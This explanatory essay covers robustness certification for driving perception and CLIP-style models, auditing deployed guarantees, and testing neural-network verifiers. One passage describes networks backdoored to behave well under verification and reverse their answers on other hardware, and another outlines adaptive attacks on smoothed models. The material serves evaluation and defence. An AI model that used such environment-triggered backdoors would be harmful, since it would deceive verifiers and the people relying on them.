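Huang and colleagues tested two detectors that fuse camera and lidar data, CLOCs and FocalsConv, along with the camera-only MonoCon and the lidar-only SECOND. They trained all four on scenes from one town in the CARLA simulator and certified them on 62 scenes from the same town. These scenes use 15 positions, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. All four models detected every car in the ordinary test. The certified percentages under rotation were:

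| Model | Detection, ±10° | Detection, ±20° | Detection, ±30° | Box overlap, ±10° | Box overlap, ±20° | Box overlap, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CLOCs (both) | 88.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100 | 69.4 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Detection" requires a confidence score of at least 0.8, and "box overlap" requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The gain of 53.23 percentage points that the paper highlights comes from the last column, where CLOCs is certified on 33 of the 62 scenes and the two single-sensor models are certified on none.

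The rest of the table does not support a general advantage for fusion. At ±20°, SECOND has box certificates for every scene, while CLOCs has them for only 69.4%. FocalsConv combines the same two sensors as CLOCs but has no box certificates. Huang and colleagues suggest that the way a model fuses its inputs affects its robustness.

SECOND's perfect box results are also doubtful because they contradict a separate test of sampling strategies. That test covers one group of these scenes, apparently 15 of the 62, and SECOND's certified rate there is 0% at ±10° and ±20°. If those zeros are correct, CLOCs is ahead at every angle in the table, so an evaluator should rerun SECOND before comparing it with CLOCs.

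To be useful, a detector needs certificates for both confidence and box overlap. SECOND's confidence is too low to report the car at a threshold of 0.8, so an accurate box would not help. CLOCs can meet both requirements at ±30° in at most half of the scenes. When the required overlap rises to 0.8, none of the four models has any certificates, even at ±10°.

Smoothing also changes how the detector responds to rotation. When Huang and colleagues searched all angles within ±20° in steps of 0.01°, the original CLOCs model kept its confidence above 0.8 in every scene, while the smoothed version did so in only half. Within ±30°, the original did so in 3.2% of scenes and the smoothed version in 50.0%. An evaluator should therefore choose the range of angles that matters before deciding whether to deploy the smoothed version.

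When the distance varied from 10 to 15 metres, CLOCs had box certificates for 48.4% of the scenes and the other three models had none. CLOCs had detection certificates for 61.3% of the scenes and MonoCon had them for 27.4%.

The experiments do not show whether using a different noise level for each sensor helps, because σ_x and σ_p were both 0.25 for rotations and both 0.5 for changes of distance.

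### Assumptions about the two sensors

COMMIT's family contains only pairs in which both sensors record the car at the same angle. Real sensors may record at slightly different times. If a car turns at 30° per second and the lidar reading is 50 milliseconds older than the image, the two record the car at angles 1.5° apart, and the certificate does not cover that pair. It also does not cover fog that affects the camera more than the lidar.

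For the grid to work, Huang and colleagues must also assume that, within a small enough interval, no two images differ by more than the images at its ends, and that the same holds for the lidar clouds. They acknowledge that this is hard to prove. They checked it on randomly chosen pairs of images from six positions, but show no such check for lidar.

It seems more likely to fail for lidar. A laser pulse that just touches the edge of a car reflects off it, but after a tiny rotation the pulse may miss the car and reflect off a wall 20 metres behind it. If that happens only in the middle of an interval, the point clouds at both ends can be almost identical while one between them has a point 20 metres farther back. The computed M_p would then be too small, and the certificate could be false. An evaluator can search for such jumps by rendering many angles within an interval, but only an analysis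 of the simulator could rule them out.

### Paths through an image generator

Rotations have a formula, and COMMIT has a simulator. For a photograph of a real street, an evaluator usually has neither a formula nor a simulator that would add realistic fog. An image generator can fill this gap. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. If z₀ produces the street in clear weather and z₁ produces it in fog, the evaluator can follow the straight line between them:

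S = {G((1 − t)z₀ + t·z₁) : 0 ≤ t ≤ 1}.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) identifies ApproxLine (2021) and GCert (2023) as the main methods of this kind. Both certify a model against changes in features such as weather or facial features, represented as changes in a generator's latent space. They build on ExactLine (2019), which finds every point along a straight line of inputs where the label changes.

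This is possible for a ReLU network because its scores along a line consist of straight pieces. Suppose that the generator and the classifier together give "pedestrian" a margin of

0.3 − ReLU(t − 0.4).

The margin stays at 0.3 until t = 0.4, then falls steadily to zero at t = 0.7. The verifier only has to find the bends and solve a linear equation on each piece to prove that the label stays the same for every t below 0.7. Large networks can have many bends, so ApproxLine replaces some of the exact calculation with approximation.

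The proof covers the pictures that G generates, so the evaluator must trust the generator. The picture at t = 0 must match the original photograph, including the distant pedestrian. The pictures along the path must show realistic fog, and nothing else that affects the answer may change. If the generator removes the pedestrian at t = 0.5, a certificate that the model answers "pedestrian" up to t = 0.7 includes pictures of an empty road. Each path also represents only one way for fog to form. The generator needs enough training images of each kind of change.

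### A rotation between two captions

In June 2026, Yang, Montague and colleagues proposed describing a change with CLIP captions instead of a generator. They use two captions that differ in one attribute, such as "a photo of a street in clear weather" and "a photo of a street in fog". All embeddings have length 1, and CLIP compares them by cosine similarity.

The method has four steps:

1. Embed the two captions as vectors u and u′. Together they span a plane, with e₁ pointing along u and e₂ at right angles to it, on the side of u′.
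2. Split the image embedding into a part within this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to the plane.
3. Rotate the part within the plane from its starting angle towards the foggy caption, and leave z⊥ unchanged.
4. Find every angle φ at which two labels have the same score.

For any two labels with caption embeddings u_c and u_d, the margin along this path is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

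where A = r·e₁·(u_c − u_d), B = r·e₂·(u_c − u_d) and C = z⊥·(u_c − u_d). The dots between vectors denote the scalar product. The label can change only where this expression is zero for some pair of labels. Solving for all pairs and sorting the solutions divides the path into intervals on which the label is constant. The calculation involves no sampling and no α.

Take an example in which the two weather captions have a similarity of 0.8, so u′ lies at an angle of 36.9° from u. Suppose the photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the clear caption and 0.24 to the foggy one. Its part within the plane then points exactly along e₁, with r = 0.30, and the rotation runs from 0° to 36.9°. For the labels "pedestrian" and "empty road", let A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = −0.01. At 0°, the margin is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so CLIP answers "pedestrian". To find the crossing, we combine the first two terms:

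0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ = 0.05 cos(φ + 53.1°).

The margin is zero when cos(φ + 53.1°) = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. This gives φ + 53.1° = 78.5°, so φ = 25.3°. The label therefore stays "pedestrian" for the first 69% of the path and then changes to "empty road".

The plane contains every difference between the two captions. If the second caption were "a foggy motorway", the path would also change the street to a motorway. Yang, Montague and colleagues therefore change only the word or phrase for the attribute. They set the end of the path either from the target caption, as here, or from a reference photograph that shows the intended change.

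### Comparison with real photographs

To test whether the path from the captions resembles a real change, Yang, Montague and colleagues collected sequences of images in which one attribute gradually changes. They fitted an arc through the images' embeddings and calculated the share of the arc on which the label stays the same. The discrepancy is the average absolute difference between this share and the share on the path from the captions. For example, if the label stays the same on 69% of the caption path and 80% of the arc, the difference for that image is 11 percentage points.

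They compared the method with ExactLine applied to a simple blend between the first and last pictures, which would turn a red car into a blue one through a double exposure of both. These are some of the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on real photographs, in percentage points:

| Dataset and change | ExactLine | End of path set by caption | End of path set by photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
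| StanfordCars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| UCF101 (actions), viewpoint | 30.1 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| DTD (textures), colour | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| FGVCAircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| FGVCAircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Caltech101 (objects), style | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |

The method works well for the colour and viewpoint of cars, but poorly for the viewpoint of aircraft, where it is hardly better than blending two pictures. For aircraft backgrounds and object styles, the caption version is slightly worse than blending, although the paper claims consistent improvement. An average error of 27 percentage points makes an individual interval almost useless, because a label certified as unchanged for the first 69% of the path might change after 42%.

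Some of the agreement may come from how the sequences were made. CLIP helped order the real photographs by their similarity to the captions, so the reference partly reflects the geometry being tested. Many of the best scores are also uninformative. When a photograph sets the end of the path, 8 of the 24 real-image comparisons have a discrepancy of exactly zero. Yang, Montague and colleagues note that this can happen when the label never changes along the reference arc, in which case the comparison does not test whether the method finds a change in the right place.

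### From the embedding path to an image

The proof covers every embedding on the path, but the original image may be the only image whose embedding lies on it. The calculation uses the image encoder only in the first step, so the certificate would be the same even if the encoder placed foggy streets in a different region. Real fog may also change z⊥, which the method keeps fixed.

Yang, Montague and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget δ, which is meant to bound the distance between the embeddings of an image and a caption with the same meaning. They prove that the label is constant for all embeddings within δ of the path wherever the margin over each rival label satisfies

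margin > δ · ‖u_c − u_d‖.

In the example, suppose the captions for "pedestrian" and "empty road" also have a similarity of 0.8. The distance between them is then 0.63, and the margin of 0.02 at the start of the path allows a δ of at most 0.03. An image and a caption that close would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9995.

CLIP embeddings do not generally come near this. Images and captions tend to occupy separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap. If a matching pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the distance between its embeddings is √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or about 1.18. When the embeddings have length 1, the margin between two labels can never exceed ‖u_c − u_d‖, so a budget of 1 or more, such as this one, rules out a certificate for any image.

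The paper does not measure δ. Its authors say this would need additional annotation and calibration, and they instead test a range of budgets chosen by the user. For each budget, they sample embeddings within δ of the path and find that the label almost always stays the same wherever the method has certified it. This checks the inequality, which they had already proved, but not whether embeddings of real images lie within δ of the path.

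It would be fairer to the method to define δ as the distance between the path and the embedding of the same street in real fog. The path starts at the embedding of the photograph rather than at a caption, so the full distance between images and captions need not matter. An evaluator could measure δ with pairs of photographs from a fixed camera. The requirement would still be strict in the example, where δ must stay below 0.03 and the whole path moves the embedding by only 0.19.

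In reply to such concerns, Yang, Montague and colleagues argue that similarities can order meanings consistently even when images and captions are far apart. In one test, they ranked captions by similarity to an image and by similarity to the caption that best matched it. The two rankings were nearly identical for some images in every group of captions, though agreement varied between images. They accept that the bound can become conservative when the modality gap is large, and leave a correction to future work. They also say that the results should complement testing for each application and are not guarantees for safety-critical deployment. In such testing, an evaluator can use the crossing at 25.3° to decide which photographs to collect first. These would show streets in moderately thick fog, where the calculation predicts that CLIP will stop detecting the pedestrian.

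## Checking that a guarantee applies to the system in use

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still not apply to the product. For example, a company might certify a model that votes over 1,000 noisy copies of each image, then sell cars that run the network once per image. Anyone who relies on a reported guarantee should make these checks:

| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
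|---|---|---|
| Does the certified model produce the answers that users get? | The certificate covers a smoothed model, but the product runs the base model. | The product answers faster than a vote would allow, or its labels differ on clean images. |
| Where in the pipeline does the evaluator measure the change? | The radius refers to the resized image, or the budget counts tokens rather than typed text. | The report gives no image size, colour scale or tokeniser. |
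| Does the budget include changes that occur in use? | The model passes because the family is tiny. | The budget is negligible when converted into grey levels, millimetres or words. |
| Are the system prompt, decoding settings and model version fixed? | The vendor changes the system after the test. | Saved test inputs give different results when rerun. |
| Does the denominator include abstentions and excluded inputs? | Hard cases disappear from the percentage. | The reported categories do not add up to the number of inputs drawn. |
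| Has the verifier passed tests with known answers? | A bug produces false proofs. | The verifier reports a proof despite a planted counterexample. |
| Does the deployed program compute the same function as the verified file? | Different code or hardware changes the output. | The two give different outputs for the same input. |

The MetaRoom benchmark in the verification competition shows why the size of the budget matters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools proved 93 of its 100 queries in 2026. But its properties concern small camera movements, such as a shift of 0.01 millimetres or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a camera on a moving car vibrates by far more.

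### Resizing, compression and tokenisation

An evaluator can convert a radius for the resized image into one for the camera image by limiting how much preprocessing can lengthen a change. Let P be the preprocessing, and suppose that for any two camera images

‖P(x) − P(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If a preprocessing step P has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, a certified radius R after preprocessing guarantees a radius of at least R/L before it. If P shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, L is 1/4, so a radius of 0.5 becomes 2.0. If P instead keeps one pixel from each block, L is 1 and the radius stays at 0.5, because an attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that P keeps.

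JPEG compression has no useful Lipschitz constant L because it rounds the numbers that describe the picture. With a rounding step of 0.1, 0.0499 becomes 0 and 0.0501 becomes 0.1, so the difference between them becomes 500 times as large. The evaluator can avoid this by adding the smoothing noise to the camera image and treating compression, resizing and the network together as the base model. The operator must then add the noise at the same point when the system is in use.

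A text tokeniser might encode "pedestrian" as one token but split the misspelling "pedestrain" into three. A certificate that covers replacing one token does not cover this typing error. It is safer to state the allowed change in characters or words, then work out how many tokens it can affect.

### Changed settings and missing cases

A certificate for an image applies to one question, one system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and one set of decoding settings. The evaluator should record these along with the model version, and keep some test inputs to rerun later. Suppose the model answered "brake" for 970 of 1,000 noisy copies of a street scene in March, but for only 900 in June. Chance would rarely produce a difference of even three percentage points, so something has changed and the March certificates no longer apply.

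The choice of denominator can change a result considerably. Suppose an operator draws 1,000 images and drops 100 because they are blurred. The system abstains on another 150 and gives a correct, certified answer on 675. The operator could report certified accuracy as 90% of answered images, 75% of usable images or 67.5% of all images drawn. Only the last figure describes how often a driver would get a certified correct answer. If blur is more common at night and in rain, the excluded images are also harder than average.

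### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Rounding can invalidate a proof by accident, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed, but an attacker can also exploit it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) builds networks with backdoors that respond to the hardware or software they run on. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. An attacker can build this sum into a network so that the network behaves well in one environment and reverses its answers in the other. Such backdoors misled every verifier the paper tested.

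This attack requires a malicious supplier who knows where the network will run. The switch responds to the environment rather than to particular inputs, so an operator could detect a crude version of the attack by running a few hundred inputs on the actual device and comparing the outputs with those of the verified file.

### Testing the verifier

Users cannot easily tell whether a verifier's proof is valid if no other tool can confirm or refute it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou reported proofs for every query in the competition's vision transformer benchmark in 2023, but these results turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

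A similar result appeared on the same benchmark in 2026. ACT, a newcomer, reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its results on other benchmarks give reason to doubt these proofs. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, ACT proved 35 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight queries that have counterexamples. All 200 vision transformer properties may be true, but an evaluator should not rely on ACT's proofs until another tool confirms them.

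Zhou and colleagues address this problem by building networks with known counterexamples:

1. They choose a random input and a random change that alters every value by 98% to 100% of the budget.
2. They train the network to mislabel the changed input by a small margin.
3. At the same time, they train it to give the correct label on nearby inputs that an attack finds, including those from the last 300 rounds of training.
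4. They attack the finished network from 1,000 random starting points, with 5,000 steps each, and with a second collection of attacks. They keep only the planted counterexamples that these attacks miss.

This produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for 10 of them, all in networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, on other kinds of network.

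α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that a pooling window always moves by its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug. Until then, agreement between the two tools was no evidence that a proof about such a network was correct. A second verifier should therefore share as little code as possible with the first.

SAT ReLU, another competition benchmark, contains both true and false properties, and its designer knows which are true. The networks are built from logical formulas. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" can become ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When every input is 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Other parts of the network rule out inputs between 0 and 1, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. In 2026, four of the 13 tools answered all 100 queries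 correctly, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties. The organisers also penalised NeuralSAT on 8 of the 60 SoundnessBench queries and α,β-CROWN on one. A penalty can mean a false proof or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample.

A test suite reveals only the bugs that its networks trigger. α,β-CROWN produced no false results on the 186 hidden counterexamples in networks without average pooling, so a suite without that operation would have revealed no errors. Before trusting a proof about a multimodal model, an evaluator should plant counterexamples in small networks that use the same operations as the model.

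Smoothing programs also need tests. A linear classifier whose boundary lies 0.3 from the image has a true radius of 0.3, so any larger certified radius is false. In 10,000 runs at α = 0.001, a correct program should certify a radius above 0.3 about ten times at most. A program that mistakenly used the raw vote share instead of its lower bound would do this in about half the runs.

### Attacking a certified system

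An adaptive attack is designed for the defence it faces. Against a smoothed model, the attacker searches for input changes that shift the whole vote, and includes the deployed system's resizing and any denoiser in the attack. If a change within the certified radius alters the model's output, either the certificate for that input is false or it does not apply to the system under attack.

One successful attack does not prove that there is a bug, because it may have broken one of the few certificates that are false by chance. But among 500 independent certificates at α = 0.001, five or more would be false by chance only about 0.02% of the time, so five successful attacks would be strong evidence of an error in the procedure. The attack must also use enough noisy copies to determine the verdict, which the attack on hybrid smoothing did not.

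A failed attack does not prove that a network has no counterexamples, as the hidden counterexamples in SoundnessBench show. In one network with 25 input values, each allowed to change by up to 0.5, the nearest correctly labelled point was on average 0.00026 away from the planted counterexample. A cube extending that far from the counterexample in every direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of the allowed set. Random sampling would almost never land in this cube, and the strong attacks did not find the counterexample.

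### An audit of a driving assistant

A hypothetical assistant receives a camera image and a driver's question, such as "Can I keep going?", and outputs "brake" or "continue". Each call takes 0.1 seconds. All figures for this assistant are illustrative.

The operator first wants to claim that the assistant rarely misses a pedestrian, which requires a bound on the failure rate. If the assistant misses none in 3,688 independent scenes with a visible pedestrian, the operator can put the miss rate below 0.1% at α = 0.025. An assistant that always brakes would also pass, so the operator runs 1,000 scenes with a clear road. If the assistant brakes in at most three of them, the operator can put the false-alarm rate below 1% at α = 0.025. The calls take about eight minutes in total. If the assistant passes both tests, the operator can say: "In scenes from version 3 of our generator, the assistant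 misses fewer than 0.1% of visible pedestrians within 20 metres and brakes on fewer than 1% of clear roads, with 95% confidence in both figures." To make the same claim about real roads, the operator would need independent encounters from real driving.

To support a claim about tampering with the image, the operator can use voting. It takes 500 images that show pedestrians and makes 1,000 noisy copies of each, with noise level σ = 0.5 and an allowed error probability of α = 0.001 per certificate. The 500,000 model calls take about 14 hours. An image needs about 880 of its 1,000 votes to be "brake" for a certified radius of 0.5. If 410 images qualify, the operator can write: "For 410 of 500 pedestrian images, the majority verdict stays 'brake' after any change to the resized image of ℓ2 length up to 0.5, with the question fixed. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false."

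The cars must then also use the vote. Processing even 100 copies one after another would take 10 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres. The operator cannot deploy the model it certified unless it can run the copies in parallel or use a much faster network.

To check whether wording affects the answer, the operator can test 20 listed phrasings on each of the 500 pedestrian images, which takes 10,000 calls and about 17 minutes. The operator might find that, with random token sampling switched off, the assistant answered "brake" to all 20 phrasings on 470 of the 500 images. For unlisted phrasings, changing the design would work better than further testing. If the part that decides whether to brake never receives the question, an engineer can prove from the program's structure that no wording affects the decision. Such a proof is impossible if a single transformer processes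 the image and the question together.

The operator may also want to claim that no sign or sticker can make the assistant continue. It cannot prove this and can only search for counterexamples. If it finds none in 50,000 attempts, which take about 83 minutes, it could write: "We attacked the assistant with 50,000 signs and stickers, and none changed 'brake' to 'continue'." Such a search does not give a failure rate.

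Suppose a small network, separate from the perception system, chooses a car's action from five numbers, including the car's speed and the reported distance to a pedestrian. A formal proof is realistic for this network because verifiers already settle every query about the five-input aircraft networks, each within 116 seconds. The proof would show that, for every speed up to 60 km/h, the controller brakes whenever the reported distance is shorter than the stopping distance. It would not guarantee braking if the perception system misses a pedestrian, because there would be no reported distance.

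### What outside evaluators can do

An evaluator's access to a model determines which methods are available:

| Access | Methods |
|---|---|
| Queries | Invariance tests, searches for failures, failure-rate bounds, certificates based on voting |
| Probabilities of every next token | BEAVER's bounds over all possible replies |
| Embeddings of images and captions | Certified paths between captions |
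| Weights | Interval and linear bounds, branch and bound, proofs about internal features |
| Control of the input pipeline | Deployment of a system that votes over noisy, masked or subsampled inputs |

Lack of access to the weights is not a major obstacle to finding failures. Jain and colleagues' survey of attacks on multimodal language models tabulates 65 studies. Of these, 36 assume that the attacker cannot see inside the model, 16 assume full access, four assume partial access, and nine mix these assumptions. An outside evaluator can also bound a failure rate, as long as the vendor keeps the model version fixed during the test.

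Voting also needs only queries, so an outside evaluator can certify a smoothed version of a proprietary model, but the vendor does not sell that version. The certificate is useful if a customer builds the vote around the vendor's model or the vendor adopts the vote itself. The queries can be expensive. At 0.2 cents each, the 500,000 queries in the driving example would cost $1,000.

To get a proof about a vendor's model, an outside evaluator needs the vendor to either share the weights or run the verifier. In both cases, the evaluator also needs evidence that the public service uses the verified weights. Comparing the two models' outputs on inputs the evaluator chooses can reveal a mismatch, but cannot prove that the models are identical.

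Even an evaluator who has the model's weights may be unable to prove that a property holds. On the multimodal benchmark in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for all 50 queries, so the results include no proved property of a multimodal network.

### Proofs relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call for developers to provide much stronger guarantees. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the world model. For the driving assistant, the world model would have to cover how pedestrians move, how cameras form images and how the car brakes.

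The best argument Dalrymple and colleagues make is that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. Their reason is that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. They also think that guaranteed-safe systems could remain competitive with others.

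*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests a way around the difficulty of verifying large networks. An automated tool analyses a trained network and writes a Python program that does the same task. The speaker's team then translates the program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and proves it correct for every input. Their example is a network that adds numbers, a task with an exact definition that the program can be proved to meet. A program extracted from a pedestrian detector might be easier to analyse than the network, but someone would still have to define which images show a pedestrian.

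Critics consider this problem fundamental because, they argue, no complete set of symbolic rules describes the physical world, and even if one did, nobody could measure the world's current state accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Social properties are even harder to guarantee, because whether a sentence causes harm depends on who reads it and what they already know. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one approach among several but says that many papers substantially over-claim.

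Proponents can reply that engineers always reason from models. A bridge calculation assumes loads and material strengths, and it is useful because others can test those assumptions. Proponents also expect AI to make formal methods more powerful, so their limited use today may be a poor guide to what will be possible.

For perception, the disagreement therefore depends on how well anyone can test the world model. The probability of failure on the road is at most the probability of failure within the model plus the probability of encountering a scene the model excludes. Suppose a proof limits the first probability to one in a billion scenes, and 30,000 independent road scenes all fit the model. With 95% confidence, the second probability is below about one in 10,000, so the combined bound is about one in 10,000. Testing the driving assistant directly on 30,000 independent road scenes without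 a failure would give about the same bound.

The proof still has two advantages. Developers can reuse the tested world model when they change the controller, as long as the new controller does not lead the car into new kinds of scene. The proof also covers the worst case within the model, including scenes that an attacker chooses. I think these advantages make the approach promising for controllers with a few measured inputs, but an attacker has many ways to produce camera images that the model does not cover.

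For language, proponents of formal guarantees can restrict their claims to properties that a program can check, such as never printing an address from a private list. Engineers can prove that an output filter enforces this rule. This approach would not work for a caption about being loved over a photograph of an empty desert, because nobody has a formula for what the caption and photograph imply together.
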